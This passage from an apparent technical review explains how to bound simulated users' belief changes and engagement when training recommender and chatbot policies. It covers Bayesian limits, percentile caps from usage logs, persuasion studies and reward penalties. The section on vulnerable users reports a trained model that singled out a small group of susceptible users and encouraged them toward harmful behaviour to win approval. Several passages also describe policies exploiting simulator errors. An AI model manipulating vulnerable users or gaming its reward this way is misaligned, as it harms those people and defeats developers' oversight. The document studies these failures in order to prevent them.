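
Deffuant and colleagues assume for simplicity that all people have the same threshold, though they see no reason to suppose that they do. In *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues (2008) gave 192 simulated people a threshold of 0.2, which by itself leaves two groups, and gave another eight a threshold of 0.4. Two groups formed, but the eight open-minded people kept talking to both and slowly drew them together. Everyone ended up in one group after about 60 exchanges per person. If simulated users influence each other, then giving them all the threshold that fits 96%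 of them can produce the wrong result for the whole population. A tighter threshold also doesn't always keep a population more divided. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes the change from many groups to one under Hegselmann and Krause's rule as irregular and non-monotonic, so raising the threshold can sometimes move a population away from consensus.

None of these bounds limits how far a user can move over a whole session. Weisbuch and colleagues also tried a threshold that shrinks as people grow more certain. The user keeps a share α of its old opinion at each exchange, takes the rest from the other person, and updates the variance *v* of the opinions it has heard:

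*v* ← α*v* + α(1 − α)(*x* − *x*′)².

The threshold is the square root of *v*. With α = 0.7, the threshold shrinks by about 16% per exchange if the user hears only opinions like its own. A policy that always presents opinions at the edge of the threshold adds variance, so the threshold shrinks by less than 5% per exchange. Summing the steps under this policy gives a maximum total movement of about 6.5 times the initial threshold. A user who starts with a threshold of 0.1 could move by about 0.65.

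A tighter way to limit total movement is to anchor the user to its starting opinion. Hegselmann and Krause discuss a model of this kind by the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen, in which

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *g* *x*₀ + (1 − *g*) × (weighted average of current opinions).

Suppose *g* = 0.5, the average puts a weight of 0.8 on the user's current opinion and 0.2 on the message, and the user starts at 0.2. If every message is at 1, the first one moves the user to 0.28, but no number of messages can move the user past one third. The anchor stops the slow drift that per-step limits allow. It also prevents anyone from fully changing their mind, however good the arguments are, which is too strict for some people and some subjects.

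### What a rational person's changes add up to

All the rules so far contain a number that someone has to choose. Bayesian probability theory, which describes how a rational person revises beliefs in response to evidence, gives a limit that needs no such number. The limit applies to a person's belief about a yes-or-no question, written as the probability *p* that they assign to "yes".

A rational person's expected next belief equals their present one:

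E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | everything known at *t*] = *p*ₜ.

If a simulated user expects tomorrow's evidence to raise their belief on average, they should already have raised it today. They can expect to change their mind, but not in a particular direction.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, use this property to link the amount a belief moves to the amount the person learns. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, and they measure movement by adding up the squares of all the changes. For a single step, multiplying out the terms gives

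(*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ)² − [*p*ₜ(1 − *p*ₜ) − *p*ₜ₊₁(1 − *p*ₜ₊₁)] = (2*p*ₜ − 1)(*p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₊₁).

The left side is the squared movement minus the drop in uncertainty. On the right, the person already knows 2*p*ₜ − 1, and the expected value of *p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₊₁ is zero. The expected squared movement must therefore equal the expected drop in uncertainty. Adding up the steps from 0 to *T* cancels all the uncertainties in between:

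E[Σ(*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ)²] = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − E[*p*_T(1 − *p*_T)] ≤ *p*₀(1 − *p*₀).

The two sides of the inequality are equal if the person ends up knowing the answer.

For a belief that starts at *p* = 0.5, the ceiling is 0.25. A change of 0.1 contributes its square, 0.01, so the ceiling allows 25 such changes on average. A belief that starts at 0.5 and moves up or down by 0.1 with equal probability also takes 25 changes, on average, to reach 0 or 1.

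Squaring the changes is essential. If the belief moves by 0.01 at a time, it needs 2,500 changes on average and covers a total distance of 25, compared with 2.5 for changes of 0.1. Smaller steps can make the total distance arbitrarily long, so Bayesian theory does not justify a limit on it.

### One step, one person and the average

The ceiling does not limit the size of any single change in belief. Conclusive evidence can move a rational person's belief from 0.5 to 1 in one step, or even from 0.05 to 1, although the second jump can happen at most 5% of the time. A clip on the size of each step rules out both jumps.

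Clipping can create an exploit in a user model that had none. Suppose a rational user is 90% sure of a claim and learns the result of a conclusive test. Its belief rises to 1 with probability 0.9 and falls to 0 with probability 0.1, so the average stays at 0.9. If changes are clipped to 0.05, the belief rises to 0.95 or falls to 0.85, and the average becomes 0.94. A policy rewarded for raising the belief then gains 0.04 on average by running the test, because the clip removes most of the rare large fall. A developer can avoid this by weakening the evidence instead of clipping the belief change. If the user knows that the test is right only 55% of the time, its belief goes to about 0.917 or 0.880, and the average is 0.9 again.

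The ceiling does not apply to each person separately either. Augenblick and Rabin use the example of someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and tracks the probability of two heads. The probability starts at 0.25, so the ceiling is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0 and the squared movement is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 0.5 and then moves to 0 or 1, for a total squared movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, but half of the possible sequences exceed it. In this example, a simulator that ended the session whenever a user passed the ceiling would cut off rational users half the time.

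A looser limit applies to one person's path. In the 2019 working paper, Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational person who starts at 0.5 has at most a 5% chance of a total squared movement above 5. A more careful proof lowers that threshold to about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true threshold is near 1.31. A user who swings between 0.1 and 0.9 four times reaches 2.56 and is almost certainly not updating rationally. Even the lowest of these thresholds is about five times the ceiling on average movement.

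When a developer averages over many simulated users, the result holds if the claims are true as often as the users initially expected. If the test set contains only true claims, belief in them should rise on average, and this rise does not indicate a fault.

The ceiling is also poor at catching steady persuasion in one direction, which is probably the exploit that developers worry about most. A user who goes from 0.5 to 1 in five equal steps has a squared movement of 0.05, only a fifth of the ceiling. If every user did this, the exploit would be detectable because their beliefs moved too little for the uncertainty they lost, 0.05 against 0.25. A developer therefore has to compare movement with the uncertainty lost, or simply check whether the average belief rises when it shouldn't.

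None of this applies directly to interests. An interest of 0.5 in cooking is not a probability, and a person's taste can change without them learning a new fact. Augenblick and Rabin show that even when a person estimates an unknown quantity, such as next year's inflation, any sequence of changes in the estimate can be likely unless one knows the range or variance of the possible values. The result could apply to a simulated interest only if the interest represented the user's estimate of something fixed, such as how much they will enjoy a certain kind of film.

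### Why realistic users can fail the Bayesian test

People do not update like Bayesians, so an accurate user model need not satisfy the equation. Augenblick and Rabin describe several common errors with one formula. In terms of odds, where a probability *p* corresponds to *p* / (1 − *p*),

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β.

A rational person has α = β = 1. Someone with α below 1 partly forgets what they knew before, and someone with β above 1 overreacts to new evidence. Either error makes beliefs move too much. Suppose a person gives a claim a probability of 0.20 and hears a report that is right 80% of the time. A rational person's belief goes to 0.50 if the report supports the claim and to about 0.06 if it doesn't, with an average of 0.20. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, it goes to 0.67 or 0.11, with an average of 0.29. On average, hearing a report makes this second person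 more inclined to believe the claim, which a policy could exploit.

Small errors of this kind can have large effects. In simulations with 20 reports, each right 75% of the time, α = 0.95 produced 14% more movement than the lost uncertainty justified, and α = 0.75 produced 144% more. Confirmation bias, with α above 1, produces too little movement. Real forecasters moved about 20% too much. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that the direction of the error depends on the strength of the evidence, so a single value of β may not fit even one person.

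Random error in reported beliefs also adds movement. If each report has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, expected movement increases by 0.005 per message. Over 50 messages, this adds 0.25, which equals the ceiling for a user who starts at 0.5.

A user model can also pass the test without behaving like a real person. If it ignores every message, its beliefs don't move and its uncertainty doesn't fall, so both sides of the equation are zero. A model that completely misunderstands the evidence also passes if its beliefs would be rational in some other situation. The equation tests whether a user's beliefs are coherent, which is the wrong target for a simulator meant to predict people, because if real forecasters' beliefs move 20% too much, simulated forecasters' beliefs should too.

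## Setting the limits from behavioral data

A simulator meant to behave like real people needs limits based on data about them. Setting a limit from this data requires choosing which quantity to limit (such as minutes per session or sessions per day), whose behavior to measure, over what period, and how rare a behavior must be before the simulator rules it out. The rarity cutoff is usually a percentile. For example, the 99th percentile of session length is the length that only 1% of sessions exceed.

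### What a percentile removes

Suppose, for illustration, that session lengths are log-normal with a median of 10 minutes, and that their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.2. Each percentile of session length is then 10 × e^(1.2*z*) minutes, where *z* is the same percentile of the standard normal distribution.

| Percentile | *z* | Cap in minutes | Sessions above the cap, per million | Share of all time in those sessions |
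|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99th | 2.326 | 163 | 10,000 | 13% |
| 99.9th | 3.090 | 408 | 1,000 | 3% |

In a million real sessions, the lower cap cuts off 10,000, or 1%, but these contain 13% of the total time. The cap therefore matters more for a policy rewarded per minute than for one rewarded per visit. The higher cap keeps nine tenths of those 10,000 sessions, but a policy that can hold a user until the cap gets 2.5 times as many minutes as it would under the lower one.

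The caps are very sensitive to σ. With σ at 1.0 they would be 102 and 220 minutes, and with σ at 1.4 they would be 260 and 757 minutes. A small error in estimating σ can therefore change a cap as much as switching between the two percentiles.

The 163-minute cap excludes only 1% of sessions, but it could also affect a much larger share of users. If everyone had one session a day and session lengths followed this distribution, about 26% of users would pass the cap at least once in a month. As with the five-exchange limit on conversations, leaving out these longer sessions may be acceptable in training but not in a safety test for harm from long use.

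### What session logs look like

Real logs have long tails too. *Beyond Screen Time* (Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues, 2026) analyzed how 243 Danish teenagers used social media apps on their phones. Over a two-week baseline, the teenagers had 159,449 sessions, which averaged 4.03 minutes, and 41% of them ended within about 39 seconds. A log-normal distribution fitted to that average and that percentage has a median just under one minute and a σ of 1.7. Its 99th percentile is about 50 minutes and its 99.9th is about three hours. These percentiles are rough estimates because the real distribution probably mixes quick checks with long viewing. Anyone who has the logs can calculate the percentiles directly.

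Usage of chatbots that play a friend or partner can have a much longer tail. The further the mean is above the median, the more a few extreme cases dominate the total. Two studies of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) and *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), report both figures. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) also reports both, for 1,000 users of the mental-health chatbot Ash over their first 28 days.

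| Data | Mean | Median | Mean / median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per Character.AI dialogue | 64.3 | 32 | 2.0 |
| Turns per Replika dialogue | 564 | 30 | 19 |
| Turns per companion-app user | 439 | 47 | 9.3 |
| Sessions per Ash user | 28.5 | 18 | 1.6 |
| Messages per Ash user | 642 | 264 | 2.4 |

If a quantity is log-normal, the ratio of its mean to its median determines σ = √(2 ln(mean/median)). The Character.AI dialogues give a σ of about 1.2, the same as in the invented example. The Replika dialogues give about 2.4, which would put the 99th percentile near 8,400 turns, but that figure is an extrapolation because there are only 47 of these dialogues. Users also chose which conversations to donate, so the true tail could be longer or shorter.

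Researchers often cap or remove extreme values before sharing their data. The Ash study capped every session at 120 minutes before adding up the time. The totals still average about 68 minutes per session, so many sessions probably hit the cap. A developer who took the 99th percentile from these data would most likely get the 120-minute cap. In another of their datasets, Schmitt and colleagues removed 83 of 1,550 users as outliers, and with them 22% of all recorded events. Some of those users probably had more events because their histories were longer, not because they were heavier users, but a percentile computed without them still describes a different population.

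The choice of population can also raise a limit. The Ash sample includes only people who were still using the chatbot in their fourth week. Limits based on this sample would be too high for a simulator of newcomers, many of whom try a chatbot once and leave.

### Choosing the quantity and the window

A limit on session length alone can miss differences in how often people return and how much they watch each day. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (Yang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed TikTok users about signs of addiction and collected viewing histories from 107 of them. Average sessions lasted about 8 to 9 minutes, with no detectable difference between people with many signs and people with few. But those with the most signs came back every four to five hours on average, compared with every nine hours for those with the fewest, and they watched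 for 87 minutes a day rather than 50.

Session length and total use can move in opposite directions. After the baseline, the Danish teenagers got an app that interrupted them when they opened social media. Their average daily use fell from 180 to 132 minutes because they opened social media less often, but their average session grew from 4.0 to 4.6 minutes.

Studies also differ on when a session ends. Yang and colleagues ended one after a gap of about three minutes. Li, Li and colleagues used 30 minutes in their chatbot study, *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026). *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) counted a new ChatGPT session when more than an hour passed between visits to the same conversation. A ten-minute break therefore starts a new session under the first rule but not under the others, so a cap in minutes applies to a simulator only if the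 simulator uses the same rule. Modest changes in the gap seem to have little effect, since Li, Li and colleagues got similar results with 60 and 90 minutes.

The limits also depend on how long the study runs. In a one-week window, someone who visits monthly appears either absent or new, and KuaiSim's ten-day cut-off causes a similar error. Long windows avoid this but mix old habits with current ones, especially when the product changes during that time.

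### How far one conversation moves a belief

For beliefs, the best data come from experiments in which people rate a statement, talk with a chatbot, and rate the statement again. In two such experiments that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024, believers in a conspiracy theory explained their reasons to a language model, which argued against them. The conversations reduced belief by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, which are large effects for this kind of research.

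In *Just the Facts*, a follow-up with 2,193 people, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered. People rated their belief from 0 to 100, and only those who started at 50 or above took part. Their average starting belief was about 81. The last column counts people who started above 50 and ended below 50.

| What participants got | Average fall in belief | Crossed the midpoint |
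|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, first experiment | 10.9 | 16.5% |
| Dialogue without facts or reasoning, first experiment | 3.8 | 5.7% |
| Dialogue, second experiment | 14.6 | 23.1% |
| One tailored message, second experiment | 11.8 | 16.8% |
| Dialogue on an unrelated topic, second experiment | 1.4 | 1.5% |

Individual changes varied widely around these averages. Someone who starts at 80 has to move more than 30 points to cross the midpoint, about three times the average change in the first experiment. The margin of error Costello and colleagues report for that average implies a standard deviation of about 21 points. Part of this variation is noise in how people use a slider, but few people crossed the midpoint after chatting about an unrelated topic, so noise cannot explain most of the large changes. A limit equal to the average effect would exclude the people who were persuaded.

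Three messages from the chatbot lowered belief by an average of 14.6 points, but a single message lowered it by 11.8 points on its own, so the first message evidently produces most of the fall. Dividing the total evenly would give a limit of about 5 points per message, or a δ of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A clip at that level would remove more than half of the average person's response to the first message. A better user model would let early messages move beliefs further than later ones that repeat the same case.

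When the chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, its effect fell by about two thirds. This supports a lower cap on step size for messages that contain no evidence than for other messages, provided the simulator can tell them apart.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar numbers for political opinions. In the study, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants could stop after two turns and had at most ten. Conversations with a persuasive model lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. When the model was one of four versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, participants moved 8.6 to 11.8 points toward the assigned position, compared with people who had no such conversation. A 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinions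 roughly 67% to 70% as far as a conversation with the same model. The figure in the conspiracy study was 79%, so both studies suggest that later messages add much less than the first.

Instructing the model to pack its replies with information raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. People in these conversations seem to have responded to what looked like evidence, whether or not it was true.

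### Weak and strong evidence

Neither experiment measures how people respond to evidence of a known strength. In the 2021 study by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, people over-reacted to weak evidence and under-reacted to strong evidence. A cap on each step trims responses to strong evidence, which are already too small, and doesn't change responses to weak evidence, which are too large.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a user gives a claim a probability of 0.50, then hears an argument with a likelihood ratio of 18.5, meaning it is 18.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A rational person would move to 0.95. A user who underweights strong evidence, raising the ratio to the power β = 0.6, would move only to 0.85. Suppose a policy instead splits the case into sixteen hints, each with a ratio of 1.2, which together are as strong as the single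 argument. If the user treats each hint separately and overweights it with β = 1.5, the belief reaches 0.99. A cap of 0.10 on belief change per message would cut the single argument's effect from 0.35 to 0.10 but would not limit any of the hints.

Whether real people can be led this way depends on whether they notice that the hints belong together. If they don't, they share the simulated user's weakness, and the user model should keep it. An experiment can test this by giving one group the whole argument and another group the pieces.

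### Data from old policies, limits for new ones

All of these numbers come from people's responses to existing systems, so a limit fitted to them would rule out more extreme behavior that a new policy might provoke.

Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind, then had the chatbot send the most promising of at least twelve candidates. With a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the persuasive effect on real people from about 6 points to about 9. A developer who had only the earlier conversations might have dismissed the extra 3 points as an exploit.

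A chatbot's tone can affect the behavioral data used to set limits. Li and colleagues randomly assigned 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a chatbot from Singapore, to a warm or a neutral persona, using the same underlying model for both. Over 18 days, the warm persona raised the number of sessions by 8.1%, total time by 10.6% and the number of exchanges by 24.2%. Each session therefore had roughly 2% more minutes but 15% more exchanges. A per-session cap on minutes based on the neutral version would have suited the warm version almost as well, but a cap on exchanges would have been too low. Later sessions that opened with social conversation became 49% more frequent, a larger change than the averages show.

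Logs can still be good enough when the new policy resembles the old ones. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, simulated new users of YouTube Music choosing their favorite artists. They trained the simulated users on logs from one policy and tested them with another. The simulation predicted that people would see 1.02% fewer artists and select 1.36% more, and after launch they saw 0.78% fewer and selected 1.17% more. The distribution of simulated session lengths was also close to the real one.

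This is one of the few cases where anyone has checked a simulator's session lengths against real people under a new policy. But the real changes were only about 1%, so a forecast of no change would have been nearly as accurate. Hsu and colleagues say their approach depends on varied training data and on a new policy that is not radically different from the old ones. Training by trial and error makes the second condition hard to guarantee, because it favors policies unlike the old ones whenever the simulator gives them higher rewards.

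Developers can widen the range of the data by recording responses to several deliberately different policies. Adding a safety margin to the old percentile is easier, but developers cannot tell from the old logs how large that margin should be. It would be wrong to provoke behavior that might hurt people, such as very long conversations during a mental-health crisis, just to measure it. For such behavior, developers have to rely on data from cases where harm has already occurred.

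### From a survey scale to a simulated belief

How far a simulator's hidden variable should move to match a 10.9-point fall on a questionnaire depends on how the simulator converts that variable into an answer. If it stores a belief as log-odds and reports it as a percentage, the drop from 80.5 to 69.6 in the first conspiracy experiment is a change of 0.59 in log-odds, while a drop of the same size centered on 50 is a change of only 0.44. Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with political opinions, which need not be a probability. A hidden variable for interest in cooking in a recommender simulator has no obvious counterpart on either questionnaire.

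Developers can avoid this problem by comparing answers instead of hidden states. They give the simulated users the same statements, conversations and sliders as the human participants, and adjust the hidden limits until the whole distribution of answers matches, including the people who barely moved and the people who moved a lot. A match doesn't fully determine the hidden states, since different ones can produce the same answers in one experiment and different answers in the next. It also doesn't show that people will act on what they say.

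### One conversation and many months

A limit per message or per conversation does little to constrain what a policy could do in six months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. If 40% remains after 30 days and the effect fades at a steady rate, about 97% of it survives each day. A daily conversation that always added 10 points would then push the total toward 333 points on a 100-point scale. The effect of each conversation must therefore shrink with repetition, but these experiments don't show how quickly. A simulator that runs for months needs a limit on total change, and at present that number would be mostly guesswork.

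Existing longer studies measure outcomes other than belief change. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, had 981 people use ChatGPT for 28 days and asked about loneliness, social contact, dependence and problematic use. The heaviest users became more emotionally dependent and socialized less with other people. Because participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum of five minutes, this does not show that heavy use caused the changes. The trial also did not track changes in specific beliefs, so it cannot be used to set the missing limit on belief change.

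### Limits for individuals

A population percentile describes any one person poorly. The Danish teenagers' average daily use ranged from about one minute to more than ten hours. A single daily limit high enough to allow the heaviest users' normal behavior would let a policy push the lightest users to hundreds of times theirs, while a limit tight enough to prevent that would rule out a heavy user's ordinary day.

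Giving each simulated user their own limit solves part of this. The developer can draw each user's typical level of use from the distribution across real people, then draw each day's limit around that level, based on how much one person's use varies from day to day. This requires repeated measurements of the same people, which session logs often contain and one-off persuasion experiments do not. If someone's belief moves 30 points in a single experiment, the developer can't tell whether that person is generally easy to persuade or heard an unusually good argument that day.

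### The people a limit deletes

The most serious objection to limits based on typical behavior is that a model can learn to target atypical users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on approval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful temptation, such as drug use. Most approved of responsible advice, but 2% approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. The model learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible, and the effect showed little sign of weakening as the group got smaller. The training did not change the model's scores on standard tests for flattery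 and toxic language.

A session cap would not have helped, because each of these conversations had only one exchange. A limit on how strongly users approve of harmful advice could have changed the result, depending on the percentile at which it was set. If the developer clips approval at the 95th percentile of users, the vulnerable 2% respond like ordinary users, and manipulating them no longer earns extra approval. Clipping at the 99th percentile leaves them unchanged. If they made up only 0.5% of users, clipping at the 99th percentile would also make them respond like ordinary users.

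Leaving these vulnerable users out of training has an advantage, because the policy can't earn reward by manipulating them. But if the policy keeps learning from real users' ratings after launch, it can still learn to manipulate them, and a test with the same limit would not detect this. The policy also gets no practice in treating vulnerable people well. A test therefore needs to include vulnerable users even if the training simulator leaves them out.

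Williams and colleagues used a language model instead of real people to supply the approval, so their experiment shows what training does if such users exist but does not measure how many there are. Phang and colleagues offer some evidence that unusual users are few but important. They used automated classifiers to look for signs of emotional use in the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. On most measures, most of these users showed such signs rarely or never. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. A percentile computed over everyone is therefore a poor description of these people, though the signs do not mean that they are easy to manipulate.

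### Different limits for different groups

Developers can respond by giving each group its own limits. Suppose that 98% of sessions follow the distribution from the invented example and the other 2% come from heavy users, whose sessions have a median of 120 minutes and a σ of 0.8. The 99th percentile of all sessions together is about 213 minutes. A cap at that point is too loose for ordinary users, cutting off only 0.5% of their sessions, and it deletes real behavior by cutting off 24% of the heavy users' sessions. Separate caps at each group's 99th percentile, 163 minutes for ordinary users and 772 for heavy users, would cut off 1% of each group's sessions.

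Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) show in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* how much results can differ between groups. They simulated three populations: one that found most content addictive, one that found most of it non-addictive, and one in between. With a recommender that maximized engagement, most of the first population developed addictive behavior while the second gradually left the platform, so an average over the two would have described neither. The groups and their settings were invented, so the study illustrates the method but doesn't supply any limits.

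To set limits from data, a developer first has to know which group each person belongs to, and usage records alone may not reveal this. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the TikTok users with the most signs of addiction, using viewing time, session size, the gaps between sessions and the share of positive videos. It found only 46% of them. A developer who relied on such a classifier would apply the limits meant for everyone else to more than half of the at-risk users. Questionnaires can group people more accurately at the start, but people change, and a policy may cause some of those changes.

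Small groups also provide little data. A study of 1,000 people would include about 20 from a group that is 2% of the population. If each contributed 50 sessions, only ten sessions would lie above the group's 99th percentile, and all ten could come from the same person.

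## Enforcing the limits: cut-offs, penalties and filters

A simulator can enforce a limit as a hard bound by clipping the response, ending the session or removing the simulated user. It can instead treat the limit as a soft bound and penalize the policy when a response exceeds it. The developer can also retrain the user model so that fewer responses exceed the limit. These methods give the policy different incentives, even when the limit is the same.

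### One exploit under several rules

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions at each of ten steps. The ordinary action earns 1 point. The extreme action earns 5 points in the simulator because of an error in the user model. The developer has set a limit of 2 points per step.

| Rule when a response exceeds 2 | Total from extreme actions | Best plan for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50 | Always extreme |
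| Clip the response to 2 | 20 | Always extreme |
| End the session, keep the 5 points | 5 | Nine ordinary actions, then an extreme one (14) |
| End the session, cancel the 5 points | 0 | Always ordinary (10) |
| Charge 0.5 points per point of excess | 35 | Always extreme |
| Charge 2 points per point of excess | −10 | Always ordinary (10) |

Clipping reduces the gain from the extreme action, but that action remains the better choice. Ending the session removes later rewards, which has less effect as fewer steps remain. If the policy can keep the points from the extreme action, it therefore waits until the last step to take it. A penalty works only above a certain rate, here 4/3 of a point, and the developer can't calculate that rate without knowing how much reward the exploit yields.

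Now suppose only one simulated user in ten responds to the extreme action, and the developer removes those users. The policy then learns to use the ordinary action, but it has no training on the kinds of people it may encounter after launch, which is also the problem with leaving out vulnerable users. Retraining the user model would replace the 5 points with an estimate from data. This is the best solution if the data include the extreme action, but if nobody has tried it, the new estimate may be no better than the old one.

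### Penalties that grow with the excess

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Virtual-Taobao*, trained a search engine for the Chinese shopping site Taobao on simulated customers. The search engine's action *a* is a list of numbers that determines how it ranks products. The reward *r* is 1 if the customer buys something and 0 otherwise. The researchers noticed that a powerful learning algorithm could do well in the simulator and poorly on the real site, and that the simulator was more accurate when the new policy resembled the old one. They couldn't measure this resemblance directly, because in practice the old policy is unavailable. But most past actions had a small norm ‖*a*‖, the length of the list when treated as an arrow, so they reduced the reward for actions with a larger one:

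*r*′ = *r* / (1 + ρ max(‖*a*‖ − μ, 0)), with ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01.

An action with a norm of up to 0.01 keeps its full reward. At a norm of 0.11 a purchase is worth 0.91, and at 1.01 it is worth 0.5. The policy therefore moves away from past actions only if the simulator predicts enough extra purchases to make up for the reduction. On the live site, the policy trained with this penalty consistently produced higher sales, in both value and number of items, than a policy trained by the same algorithm without it. This is good evidence for the penalty, because it was the only intended difference between the two policies and the test measured purchases by real customers.

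The penalty applies to the search engine's actions and does not change the simulated customers. It keeps the policy to actions for which the user model has data, but a large enough error in the simulator can still outweigh it. Real customers bought something on about one page in ten. If the simulator wrongly tripled that rate for an action with a norm of 1.01, the action would still earn 50% more than an ordinary one after the penalty. The formula also works only if rewards are never negative. If an action lost money, dividing the loss by a larger number would shrink it, so the formula would favor extreme actions.

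Subtracting the penalty avoids that problem. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, apply a general method of this kind, called MOPO, to recommenders. The policy receives *r* − λ*p*, where *p* measures how uncertain the user model is about a response. MOPO comes with a guarantee. Let *Ŝ*(π) be a policy's score in the simulator, *S*(π) its score with real people, and *P*(π) its average penalty before multiplying by λ. Suppose that λ*P*(π) is at least as large as the gap between *Ŝ*(π) and *S*(π) for every policy. Training picks the policy π* with the highest penalized score, so for any other policy π,

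*S*(π*) ≥ *Ŝ*(π*) − λ*P*(π*) ≥ *Ŝ*(π) − λ*P*(π) ≥ *S*(π) − 2λ*P*(π).

With real people, the trained policy therefore scores at least as high as any other policy's score minus twice that other policy's penalty. This guarantee holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the simulator's error. Developers can't measure that error without real responses, so they use something they can compute instead, such as the disagreement between several user models.

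In recommenders, this substitute pushes the policy toward popular categories, because user models are most uncertain about items that the old recommender rarely showed. Gao and colleagues measured this effect in an environment built from the responses of 1,411 people who had each watched the same 3,327 videos. The penalty raised the reward per recommendation from 0.770 to 0.892, but sessions shortened from 15.6 recommendations to 12.8, and the share from the most popular categories rose from 36% to 48%. Total reward fell slightly, from 12.0 to 11.4, a difference well within the spread of the results. Adding a bonus for situations in which the old recommender had shown a wide variety of items lengthened sessions to 26.7 recommendations and raised total reward to 20.5.

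These session lengths depend on the researchers' choice to make the simulated user leave if a recommendation repeats a category from the last four rounds. Logs from a video app and a music service support the general idea. Among people with similar activity, those who saw or heard more repetitive content were usually less likely to return the next day. But the logs don't show that people leave after a single repeat.

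### Making the end of a session costly

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. Its method, tested on simulated robots, divides situations into known ones, where the model's accuracy is guaranteed, and unknown ones. If the policy acts in an unknown situation, the simulation moves permanently to a state called HALT, where the policy loses κ points at every later step. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that MOPO works in a similar way, except that it subtracts from the reward instead of cutting the simulation off.

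The repeated charge matters when rewards can be negative. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant that ends the simulation without a charge, so the policy earns zero from then on. This deters the policy from crossing the boundary when its expected future reward is positive. But if it would lose an average of 0.2 points at every future step, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, its expected loss from continuing is 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2 points. It can avoid that loss by crossing the boundary.

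Kidambi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the simulated score can exceed the real one. If the simulator starts from the right mix of situations, the excess is at most

2γ*R*α / (1 − γ)²,

where *R* is the largest possible reward per step, γ is the discount per step, and α is the largest error in the probability of any outcome in a known situation. With *R* = 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.01, the excess is at most 1.8 points, out of a maximum score of 10. With γ = 0.99 the formula gives 198 points out of a maximum of 100, so the guarantee is worthless. Small errors inside the boundary can add up over a long simulation, however firmly the boundary itself holds.

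### Training the user model to match real behavior

Developers can also try to reduce these errors at the source. Shi and colleagues used adversarial training, in which a second program learns to tell simulated interactions from recorded ones and the user model earns reward for fooling it. Ordinary adversarial training generated too many customers of the most common types, so they added terms that pulled the mix toward the real one. They also trained the simulated customers together with an imitation of the search engine, so that the customers could respond to more than one policy. They trained search policies on one day's data and tested them in simulators built from later data. After a month, a policy trained with customers that had simply learned each response separately from the records did worse than random ranking. The policy trained with the adversarial customers lost its advantage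 more slowly.

*Environment Reconstruction with Hidden Confounders for Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation* (Shang, Qin and colleagues, 2019) extended this method to drivers at the ride-hailing company DiDi Chuxing. Its user model includes a hidden influence for factors such as special events, which affect drivers but don't appear in the records. The paper's comparison shows that predicting single steps well is a poor test of a user model. Plain imitation gave the recorded steps a higher likelihood than Shi and colleagues' method, but over time the completed orders it simulated had almost no correlation with the real ones (−0.02), compared with 0.81 for Shi and colleagues' method and 0.79 for the new one. In live tests in three cities, a policy trained with the new user model raised completed orders by 11.7% and drivers' income by 8.7% over the existing policy.

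Developers of chat assistants can train the user model on real users' messages. Suh and colleagues tested their assistants on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real conversations, with language models as judges. The assistant trained with this kind of user model beat the untrained assistant in 68.4% of comparisons, against 61.3% for the assistant trained with the best role-playing user model. Basing the user model trained on real messages on a larger language model raised the win rate to 75.0%, but larger role-playing models brought no detectable improvement. *MIMESIS* combines training on human conversations with rewards for 13 realistic patterns of behavior. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine user models.

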